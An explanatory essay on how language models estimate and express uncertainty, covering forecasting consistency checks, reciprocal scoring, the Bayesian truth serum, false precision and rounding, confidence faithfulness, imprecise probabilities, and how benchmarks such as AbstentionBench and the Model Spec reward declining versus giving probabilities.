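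Researchers asked 15 models 14 logically related questions about the next day's return on each of various shares, using a separate session for each question. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. When it received all 14 questions in one message, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A model asked about a disputed event should therefore list every explanation and give all the probabilities in the same reply.

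*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten logical checks. The table shows four of them, with results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on questions from forecasting sites. An answer fails if it is at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to a statement and 60% to its opposite.

| What the model estimates | What consistency requires | How often o1-mini failed | Does always saying 50% pass? |
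|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its opposite | They add up to 100% | 58% | Yes |
| The same question in different words | The answers match | 56% | Yes |
| A statement and something that follows from it | The consequence is at least as likely | 27% | Yes |
| A, then B if A happens, then both | The first two multiplied give the third | 41% | No, because 50% × 50% = 25% |

A model that knows nothing about Covid-19 can pass the simplest consistency tests by giving 50% to each of two explanations, though it would fail if it gave 50% to each of three, because the total would be 150%. Someone with fanatical beliefs can pass every test. Andrews and Sarkar point out, for example, that a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

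Some checks track accuracy more closely than others. For the check in the last row, Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a model's inconsistency and its Brier score on the forecasting-site questions. For a statement and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. Part of any such correlation arises because better models do better at most things. Adjusting one model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy. Passing a check therefore proves very little, although failing one does prove that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

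These tests can also expose faults in judgments that involve values, even when the right decision is unknown. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Another approach is to score forecasters against one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following procedure:

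1. Recruit people who have forecast accurately on questions with known outcomes.
2. Divide them into groups that can't communicate.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group.
4. Give the largest prizes to the people who come closest.

If forecasters are rewarded for matching another group's answer and expect that group to research the question carefully, their best guess at its answer is their own best guess at the truth. However, they can also win by agreeing on a lazy answer. For example, three people might be asked to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modeling gives 500 million. If they win a prize whenever all their answers match, they could all write zero and win. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the modeling, the others can match that person only by doing it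 too.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on ten questions that would soon have answers, on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They divided 1,284 online participants into three groups: one competed for prizes for accuracy, one competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and one could win prizes only by lottery. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which included participants' full ranges, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. Prizes for predicting other people's forecasts therefore motivated participants almost as well as prizes for predicting the facts.

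The researchers then asked two teams of a dozen top forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under various policies. This is the factual half of the question about masks, and no outcome could settle it, because nobody can observe the deaths under policies that weren't adopted. The teams reached similar recommendations, which the researchers think have held up.

The method can also penalize people for knowing more than others. A forecaster who finds an important article in a little-known language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. People tend to search in the same places, so the real chance is probably higher.

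A mistake that everyone shares is harder to fix. Top forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so reciprocal scoring would have penalized anyone who predicted its speed correctly. The problem would be worse with AI forecasters, because copies of one model would predict each other very well and earn high scores for making the same mistakes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) nevertheless recommends the method for long-range risks, where the alternative is often no score at all.

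### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec published a different method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It doesn't require people with a track record. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share),

using a geometric average, and people earn further points for predicting the shares accurately.

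Suppose 30% of a group of virologists say that Covid-19 had a research-related origin, but on average the group predicted that 20% would say so. That answer scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.41. The other answer, which 70% gave and the group predicted 80% would give, scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) ≈ −0.13.

The formula rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Virologists who privately suspect a research accident will usually give a higher estimate of how many colleagues share that suspicion than other virologists do. They should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common the suspicion is, which makes their honest answer the one most likely to score well.

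*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize those, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

A related method tries to find the correct answer by choosing the one that is more popular than people predicted. If you ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, perhaps 60% will say yes, but the crowd will predict 75%, because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong. "No" is more popular than predicted, and it is correct. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Surprising Popularity* that the method doesn't require anyone running it to learn the truth later, so people could apply it to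 almost any subject, even the morality of abortion.

They could, but the result might not mean much. The method works for Philadelphia because some people have information that others lack. If a conspiracy theory spreads quietly, more people may believe it than anyone predicted, and the method will favor it. Finding that a moral view is surprisingly common shows that people misjudged what their neighbors think, but it doesn't show that the view is right. The truth serum itself aims only to get people to report what they believe. It also assumes many respondents who start from similar background beliefs, and a thousand copies of one model would hardly count as a thousand respondents.

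### If, because and what if

The policy question Karger and colleagues gave their teams was causal. A conditional question, such as "How many people will die if the government orders masks?", can have a very different answer from a causal one, because governments are more likely to order masks when an epidemic is bad.

Suppose a mild wave and a severe wave are equally likely, and an order cuts deaths by 20% in either.

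| Wave | Chance of an order | Deaths without an order | Deaths with an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Severe | 90% | 500,000 | 400,000 |

If all we learn is that the government issued an order, the wave is 90% likely to be severe, and the correct conditional forecast is

0.1 × 80,000 + 0.9 × 400,000 = 368,000 deaths.

If we learn that it issued none, the forecast is

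0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 500,000 = 140,000 deaths.

To find the causal effect of a mask order, we have to average over both waves, which gives 240,000 deaths with an order and 300,000 without one. A careless reader would instead conclude that masks kill 228,000 people. Karger and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately and that nothing else changes. Alexander describes another approach, in which an AI makes a forecast for every combination of the relevant conditions and then compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a model. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

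In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tested causal forecasts with the strategy game Freeciv. In a saved game, they changed a civilization's form of government or added gold to its treasury, then let the game continue.

In November 2026, a larger version, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 models. The researchers paused eight games and replayed each 1,000 times from the same point, so the share of replays in which an event happened gave its true probability. Each model forecast an event from a written report on the game, then forecast it again after it was given one true fact about what came next.

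When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five points, models adjusted their estimates in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often adjusted by the wrong amount, and on average their forecasts were no more accurate after learning the fact than before. Using the base rate from other games would have been more accurate than any of the models.

Lee and colleagues also tested a causal question in a simulated epidemic. They told models that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would then become infected. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. But only 7 of 24 models beat a set of textbook equations at forecasting the epidemic without a vaccine.

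The models may be somewhat better than these results suggest. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting that most of them offered, and the models saw only a report, while the true probabilities came from the complete saved game. Success in a game also proves little about governing a country, and *CivWorldBench* (2026), another Freeciv benchmark, makes the same point about policy advice in its ethics statement. But some of the errors also appear in real-world forecasts. When models gave an outcome a 25% chance of exceeding some level, it did so 56% of the time in the longer Freeciv forecasts and 82% of the time in forecasts of historical US measles outbreaks.

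A model that answers a causal question should therefore express more confidence in the direction of an effect than in its size. It could answer that a mask order would very probably have reduced deaths, but give a wide range for the number of deaths prevented.

Historical counterfactuals are harder still because nobody can observe what would have happened, but some are easier to estimate than others. Researchers can estimate what a national mask order would have done by comparing states that had mask orders with states that didn't. They have no similar set of cases for an America that lost its War of Independence, and each step further from real events requires another guess. A model can offer a plausible story about the first few years, but any probability it gave about life there in 1900 would be close to invention.

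### When an open question closes

In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so a model should search before it calls a problem unsolved.

The solutions also allow some earlier estimates to be scored. In mid-2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Their estimate gets a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The median expert's estimate from 2025, a 60% chance by 2040, scores 0.16.

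The experts look far wiser, but the two forecasts imply almost the same rate of progress. If AI has a 6% chance of solving a problem each year, the chance that it solves at least one in 15 years is

1 − 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 60%.

The experts scored better mainly because their question allowed more time. To compare old estimates fairly, researchers need to use ones with the same deadline, or at least compare each one with a simple baseline for the same period.

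Researchers could also test a model's estimates of whether a conjecture is true. If a model's training data ended in 2025, it can't include proofs from 2026. With its search tool turned off, the model could give a probability for each conjecture settled since then, and researchers could score the answers immediately.

A probability of 80% can be a sensible estimate for an unproved mathematical conjecture, because neither people nor models can work out everything that follows from what they know. Strictly speaking, the estimate is inconsistent, because a perfectly consistent reasoner would already give 100% to any conjecture that follows from the axioms of mathematics. Someone who had the proof could bet against a forecaster who said 80% and be certain to win.

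The problems that AI has solved may not be typical of those that remain. A single counterexample can disprove a false conjecture, while proving a true conjecture may take hundreds of pages, so false conjectures could be overrepresented among the problems solved early. A model that was well calibrated on the solved problems might then underestimate the probability that the remaining conjectures are true.

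## When does a stated number claim more than the model knows?

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. Someone who gives an unproved conjecture an 80% chance of being true may not be able to explain why they didn't say 79% or 83%. The October 2025 *Model Spec* contains an example of false precision, apparently by accident. To show that a model should search for recent figures, OpenAI approves a reply that puts Paraguay's population at "approximately 6,972,807" and rejects one that gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644. Paraguay can't have grown by 14% in a little over two years, so at least one figure is off by hundreds of thousands, and the last three digits of the approved figure are meaningless.

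People who dislike a figure such as "73%" may have any of three complaints:

- The number is wrong. If events to which a model gives 73% happen half the time, the model is badly calibrated, and rounding to 70% will hardly help.
- The number is finer than the evidence supports. The model could as easily have said 70% or 75%, so it should round.
- The number hides how little evidence lies behind it. Rounding can't fix this, and the model has to say something about the evidence as well.

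### Two kinds of 50%

Suppose someone has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got heads about half the time. You would give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. If two wrestlers you have never heard of are about to fight, you might also give each a 50% chance. Your estimate for the coin will still be 50% after it lands heads once more, but your estimate for the fight should change a lot if you learn that one wrestler has won their last five matches.

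Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, express this difference with a beta distribution, which spreads belief over many possible probabilities. Two numbers set its shape. Roughly speaking, they count the past cases in which the event happened and those in which it didn't. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have an average of 60%, but they respond differently to news. If the event happens in the next ten similar cases, the averages become

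Beta(30, 20): (30 + 10) ÷ (50 + 10) ≈ 67%

Beta(3, 2): (3 + 10) ÷ (5 + 10) ≈ 87%.

Dai and colleagues trained a small model to turn another model's forecast into a distribution of this kind. It couldn't learn how wide to make the distribution from outcomes alone, because a 60% forecast gets the same score whether it comes from 50 cases or five. So they also trained it on how much human forecasters had disagreed, or how much market prices had moved. Its widths predicted the size of forecasting errors better than models' stated confidence did. But disagreement is an imperfect substitute for missing evidence, since forecasters can agree and be wrong, as many were about AI progress.

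### How much does rounding lose?

Many foreign policy analysts avoid numerical probabilities because they think world politics is too complicated for such numbers. A leading textbook on intelligence work asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction".

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this view with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers divided the probability scale into a few intervals, rounded each forecast to the middle of its interval, and measured how much this increased its error, using the Brier score. On a three-step scale, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows the median increase in error across questions.

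| Scale | Untrained people working alone | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 9.9% | 30.1% | 141.7% |
| Three equal steps | 3.6% | 11.0% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal steps | 0.2% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Seven official US intelligence steps | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Coarse scales therefore discard the most information from the best forecasters. The 0.2% loss was not statistically significant, but all the others were.

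The large percentages make the effect look bigger than it is, because superforecasters often had very little error to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event 2% and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three steps, raises the score to 0.028, which is about 70 times as much error but still a good score.

When superforecasters' forecasts were rounded, most of the lost accuracy came from those near 0% and 100%. Rounding to seven equal steps increased error by an average of 1.8% for forecasts near 50% and 85.8% for those in the lowest and highest steps. The official intelligence scale also has seven steps, but its end steps are much narrower, which probably explains why rounding to it added so little error.

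For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, which gives some support to the concern that precise numbers encourage overconfidence. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", although coarse scales discard information from the most accurate forecasters.

The study also estimated how many equal steps each person could divide the probability scale into before finer steps stopped making a detectable difference. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 steps, each about nine percentage points wide, while ordinary forecasters averaged around four. These figures probably understate people's ability, because a small benefit is hard to detect in a limited number of forecasts. They are still good evidence for distinguishing 60% from 70%, but much weaker evidence for distinguishing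 60% from 61%.

The researchers rounded the forecasts afterwards, so they didn't test what happens when people choose words or coarse categories themselves. The forecasts all came from human volunteers and were made 76 days ahead on average. An AI model may be able to use more or fewer steps than these people.

### When another digit is worth having

A forecast that is *d* away from the true probability adds *d*² to the expected Brier score. Rounding 73% to 70% adds 0.0009 if 73% was exactly right. If a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, rounding them all to the nearest ten points adds about 0.1² ÷ 12 ≈ 0.0008 on average. Rounding them all to 25% or 75%, whichever is closer, adds 0.5² ÷ 12 ≈ 0.021, about half the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters on ForecastBench.

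Rounding also costs the cake seller very little. With $100 of cakes at stake, a forecast that is off by three percentage points costs at most $3 a day on average, because it leads to a wrong decision only when the true chance of rain is within three points of the threshold.

A small difference between probabilities can matter much more when they are near zero. Suppose a flood would destroy a $300,000 house. If the yearly chance of a flood is 0.1%, the average loss is $300 a year, but if it is 1%, the average loss is $3,000. If a model rounds both to "about 0%", the owner can't use its estimate to decide how much insurance is worth paying for.

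Checking a fine distinction between probabilities takes a lot of data. It would take roughly 1,000 forecasts of "60%" with known outcomes to tell whether they come true 60% or 63% of the time. About 100 would be enough to tell 60% from 70%.

### Where a model's numbers come from

A language model can write "73%" the way it writes any other text, by choosing a likely continuation. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether the model worked it out from past cases or only imitated how people express confidence.

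People prefer round numbers. In the tournament data that Friedman and colleagues studied, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten, and another 25% were other multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues reported in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) that models' stated confidence also clustered on multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%. Using multiples of five is reasonable if the model can't make finer distinctions. Using the same few high numbers for easy and hard questions is worse, because the numbers then don't separate what the model knows from what it doesn't.

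Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found an extreme case of this in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They gave it 450 short stories, each with a question. Only 150 of the stories contained enough information for a definite answer. In one of the other 300, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, but not the black one, and the question is whether it is in the yellow one.

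The model responded in one of three ways: in words, such as "is" or "might be"; with an answer or "I don't know"; or with a confidence score from 1 to 5. The researchers counted only a 5 as certain.

| Way of responding | Expressed certainty when the story left the answer open |
|---|---|
| Words | 14% |
| An answer or "I don't know" | 27% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% |

When the answer could be determined from the story, the model consistently expressed certainty in all three formats. On the numerical scale, it gave almost everything a 5, so readers could learn very little from its score.

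The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of numbers. In the version with words, the researchers started the model's reply with "The stamp", so it only had to continue with a verb such as "is" or "might". They also told it when to say "I don't know". In the numerical version, the model had to score its confidence before giving any answer. A 5 could have meant that it was certain, correctly, that the question couldn't be settled.

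The study tested one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, and it used a five-point scale rather than percentages. The researchers cite other work in which larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduced overconfidence. The result is a reason to test a model's numbers before relying on them, but it doesn't show that current leading models are worse with numbers than with words.

A second experiment may help explain why the formats differed. The researchers identified 20 patterns of activity inside the model that pushed it toward words such as "might". Strengthening these patterns corrected 32 of 34 mistakes in the version with words and 30 of 82 in the version that allowed "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 on the numerical scale. In this model, largely separate processes seem to have produced the scores and the hedges.

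Larger models' stated confidence can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 94% for Sonnet 5. These percentages are rough because the models made only nine and eight mistakes, respectively.

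The researchers then kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for the model's confidence. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For between 4% and 9% of the answers, it crossed 80%, which would change the decision of someone using 80% as a threshold. If rewording the request moves a model's confidence from 73% to 78%, the model shouldn't report it to the nearest percentage point.

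A developer could ask for the same estimate in several ways and use the spread to decide how far to round. But a small spread wouldn't prove the estimate was good. When Meyer and colleagues asked the trivia questions again, the models repeated some of their mistakes every time.

### Does what a model says match its internal confidence?

A model can also mislead people by sounding more certain than it is internally. Researchers call a model's expressed confidence "faithful" if it matches its internal confidence, which they often estimate by asking the same question many times. If a model names Elmo as the culprit in six out of ten replies and other characters in the rest, its internal confidence in Elmo is about 60%, so saying "It was Elmo" without qualification isn't faithful.

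Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, scored how well the wording of three small open models matched the models' internal confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt, and no more than 0.59 when asked to express uncertainty.

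The researchers then collected each model's own answers, added a hedge that matched how often the model gave each one, and trained the model on these hedged answers. The best version of this method raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. One model's accuracy on three sets of questions fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

The training also produced some odd replies. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, one model answered that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. The answer may accurately describe the model's internal state, but a person would more naturally say, "I don't know. My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but it's probably wrong."

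Models that reason at length have the same problem. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that reasoning training alone did not make the models' wording reflect their confidence more faithfully. Prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed to help these.

They measured internal confidence in three ways: from the model's internal activity, the probabilities it gave to possible next words, and how consistently it repeated each step of its reasoning. The table gives averages for two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

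| Model | Confidence in its wording | Internal confidence by the three measures | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 68% | 71%, 73%, 65% | 6% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 82%, 61%, 70% | 11% |

For QwQ-32B, the measures differ by as much as 21 points on the same text. A model may have no single internal number for its wording to match.

DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording was close to all three measures on average, although it got almost every question wrong. The confidence figures cover every step of the reasoning, and some steps may have been right even when the final answer was wrong. But a model whose wording faithfully reflects its confidence can still be badly calibrated, because it may be more confident than it should be.

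### Giving a range of probabilities

If a model doesn't have enough evidence for a single probability, it could give a range, such as "between 30% and 70%". The philosopher James Joyce defended ranges in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), arguing that beliefs should be only as definite as the evidence.

His example is a coin that could be biased in any way and to any degree. Someone might treat every possible bias as equally likely, which gives heads a 50% chance. That looks like a modest way to represent ignorance, but it implies some very exact beliefs. In 100 tosses, every number of heads from 0 to 100 would be equally likely, so the chance of fewer than 17 heads would be

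17 ÷ 101 ≈ 16.8%.

This is slightly more than the 16.7% chance of rolling a one with a fair die, so the person should prefer to bet on fewer than 17 heads than on rolling a one. Joyce thinks that someone who knows nothing about the coin has no good reason for that preference. He would represent their belief with a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

Adam Elga objected in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, published the same year. Suppose someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other:

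- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them. But if your range is 10% to 80%, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in the range and not at others, so you could apparently turn down both and miss out on a guaranteed $5. Elga argued that no good rule for acting on ranges avoids this problem.

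One reply is that someone who knows both bets are coming should judge them together. Elga answers that a bet you have already declined shouldn't affect whether the next one is worth taking.

Elga's argument is about what people should believe and do. A model that reports a range isn't placing bets, but the user still has to act. A cake seller who should hire a canopy if the chance of rain is above 20% can't tell from "10% to 40%" whether to hire one. Friedman and colleagues point out that if every probability in a range is equally plausible, the range has the same expected value as its midpoint, so the cake seller might as well act on 25%.

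A range is more useful for deciding whether to find out more. Suppose the chance of rain is either 10% or 40%, with each equally likely, and a phone call would reveal which. Without calling, the cake seller acts on 25% and hires the canopy for $20. After calling, they would go without it on the 10% days, losing $10 on average, and hire it on the others:

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $20 = $15.

The call is worth up to $5, but it would be worth nothing if the chance were known to be 25%. The best reply would therefore be "about 25%, but it could turn out to be 10% or 40% once the evening forecast is in", which gives the cake seller a number to act on and a reason to wait.

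### Separate scales for likelihood and evidence

Some organizations describe the evidence separately from the probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses two scales. Its likelihood scale gives terms fixed probability ranges, such as 66% to 100% for "likely" and 90% to 100% for "very likely". Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence.

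A separate judgment of the evidence is especially useful when the numbers come from a simulation. Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, warns against giving policymakers a model's raw output as a direct projection of infections or deaths. A simulation's range reflects only the uncertainty its designers included. If they left out the possibility that people would stay home without being told to, the range could be narrow and wrong.

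American intelligence agencies also distinguish likelihood from confidence. Under their definitions, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The agencies' 2015 standards bar analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

Even intelligence agencies can blur the distinction between likelihood and confidence. Friedman and colleagues discuss a 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election. The report included a guide to likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader couldn't tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or about how good the evidence was.

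The CIA was clearer in its later judgment on Covid-19, because it said that a research-related origin was more likely and that its own confidence was low. But if an analyst has already lowered an estimate from 80% to 60% because the evidence is thin, a reader who sees "low confidence" may mistakenly lower it again. A model can prevent this by saying that its probability already allows for the weak evidence and by naming what would change the estimate.

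### OpenAI's default against percentages

The October 2025 *Model Spec* tells models to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly asks for them. It suggests "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess, and "I think" or "it might be" when it has one that could easily be wrong.

OpenAI recommends round numbers and ranges for uncertain quantities. It accepts "over 100" or "100-150" for the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, but rejects "127". This protects well against false precision. Unlike a range of probabilities, a range of quantities can also later prove right or wrong.

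OpenAI's notes on its August 2026 revision list a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but no change to the default on percentages. OpenAI reorganized its guidance on October 29, 2026, a year after the version containing this default, and may have changed the default then.

Words are a reasonable default because most people don't want a percentage attached to every fact in a conversation, and "I think the film came out in 1994" is usually enough. A model whose numbers are less reliable than its words would also do less harm by leaving the numbers out. People can have a similar problem. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) found in survey experiments that national security professionals became more cautious about risky actions when they read numerical probabilities, but more overconfident when they had to produce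 the numbers themselves.

Forecasters would object that the default discards useful information. A plain statement, "I think" and "I don't know" form roughly a three-step scale, and rounding forecasts to three steps increased superforecasters' typical error by more than half. Readers also disagree about what the words mean. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

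The default therefore seems reasonable for everyday facts and poor for forecasts, where the probability is often the whole answer. OpenAI's own rule of thumb is to communicate uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. If the user will act differently at 30% and 70%, "I think so" doesn't tell them enough. A question such as "What are the chances?" should count as an explicit request for a number, but many people ask "Will it happen?" instead.

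### One reply written four ways

Suppose a rail strike has begun, and someone with a ticket for the 20th asks whether it will be over by then. A model finds 12 similar strikes, eight of which ended in time. It also learns that the two sides will meet on Thursday. It could reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|
| "There is a 66.7% chance that the strike will be over by the 20th." | The figure is just 8 ÷ 12. If one of those strikes had gone the other way, it would have changed by eight points. |
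| "The strike may well be over by the 20th, but nobody can be sure." | One traveler might take this to mean 40% and another 80%. |
| "There is about a 65% chance that it will be over by the 20th." | The traveler can act on this, but can't tell whether the estimate is firm or likely to change. |
| "About 65%. Eight of 12 similar strikes ended in time, which isn't much to go on. Thursday's talks could move this to about 85% or 45%, so it may be worth waiting before you book a bus." | The traveler gets a usable number, the evidence behind it and a date when a better estimate should be available. |

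The last reply contains the most numbers, but it is a weaker claim than the first. Its figures must also be consistent. If the talks are equally likely to succeed or fail, the current estimate of 65% should equal the average of 85% and 45%, and it does. If the average expected estimate for Thursday were higher than 65%, the current estimate should already be higher too.

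## Do tests and training reward declining or estimating?

A traveler might find the last of those four replies most useful, but a model learns to write the kind of reply its developer rewards. Developers score replies in tests to compare models, and in training to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some scoring rules favor guessing, some favor declining, and some favor giving a probability.

### One reply under four rules

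Suppose someone asks whether the central bank will cut interest rates in March, and a model replies, "About 30%, but nobody can know yet."

Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point to a reply that matches the outcome and 0 to anything else. If the bank leaves rates unchanged, a strict grader gives this reply 0 because it doesn't give a definite "no". A lenient grader might read 30% as "no" and give it the point. The exact figure makes no difference to either grader's mark, since "about 5%" and "about 45%" would score the same.

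The reply passes AbstentionBench. Models are supposed to abstain on the test's questions about the future, but a well-hedged forecast counts as abstaining. An answer of "About 90%, but nobody can know yet" would also pass, because the automated judge is instructed to ignore accuracy.

A forecasting test such as ForecastBench scores only the probability. A reply that gives a 30% chance of a rate cut gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the bank doesn't cut rates and 0.49 if it does, with or without the words "nobody can know yet". "I don't know" contains no probability, so the tester has to drop the question or fill in a number such as 50%.

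The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a central bank will cut rates. If that counts as a hedged "no", it ranks second, above declining, when the bank leaves rates alone, and fourth, below declining, when the bank cuts them.

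The table compares four replies, assuming that the bank leaves rates alone.

| Reply | Right-or-wrong grading | AbstentionBench | Brier score (lower is better) | *Model Spec* ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 1 | Fails | 0 | 1st |
| "I don't know." | 0 | Passes | None, or 0.25 if counted as 50% | 3rd |
| "About 30%, but nobody can know yet." | 0 or 1 | Passes | 0.09 | 2nd |
| "About 90%, but nobody can know yet." | 0 | Passes | 0.81 | 4th |

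A flat "no" is the best reply under three of the rules and the only reply that fails AbstentionBench. If the bank had cut rates, "no" would have been the worst reply under the *Model Spec* ranking and the Brier score. It would still have failed AbstentionBench, the only one of the four rules whose result does not depend on the outcome.

The *Model Spec* ranking has a different problem. Calibrated forecasts of 30% come true three times in ten, and each time the ranking puts the forecast below no answer at all. Whether the forecasts are worth making overall depends on the gaps between the ranks, which OpenAI didn't specify. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points, and the model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right. Its average scores are then

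Confident answer: 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

Hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

No answer: 0.

The model should decline when *p* is below 50%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and answer confidently above 75%. On a yes-or-no question, one side always has a chance of at least 50%, so with these thresholds the model never has to decline. But in an election with ten candidates, the favorite may have a 30% chance, so the model should decline even if "Garcia is the favorite, at about 30%" is what the user wanted to know.

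OpenAI tests its models against the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 short conversations covering 225 of the spec's rules, graded by GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. With an average of fewer than three conversations per rule, the test can't show whether a model hedges well.

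### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench by reviewing 82 existing datasets and keeping the ones in which a model should abstain on at least some questions. They also made new unanswerable questions by deleting the background from math and science problems. The benchmark has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to identify models that abstain too readily.

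The researchers sorted the questions into six scenarios. The right-hand column shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, abstained when it should have.

| Scenario | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | 53% |
| Stale information | What is a TV show's current audience score? | 95% |
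| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted answer | 73% |
| Missing context | What dose does my dog need, at 5 mg per kg? | 69% |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | 82% |

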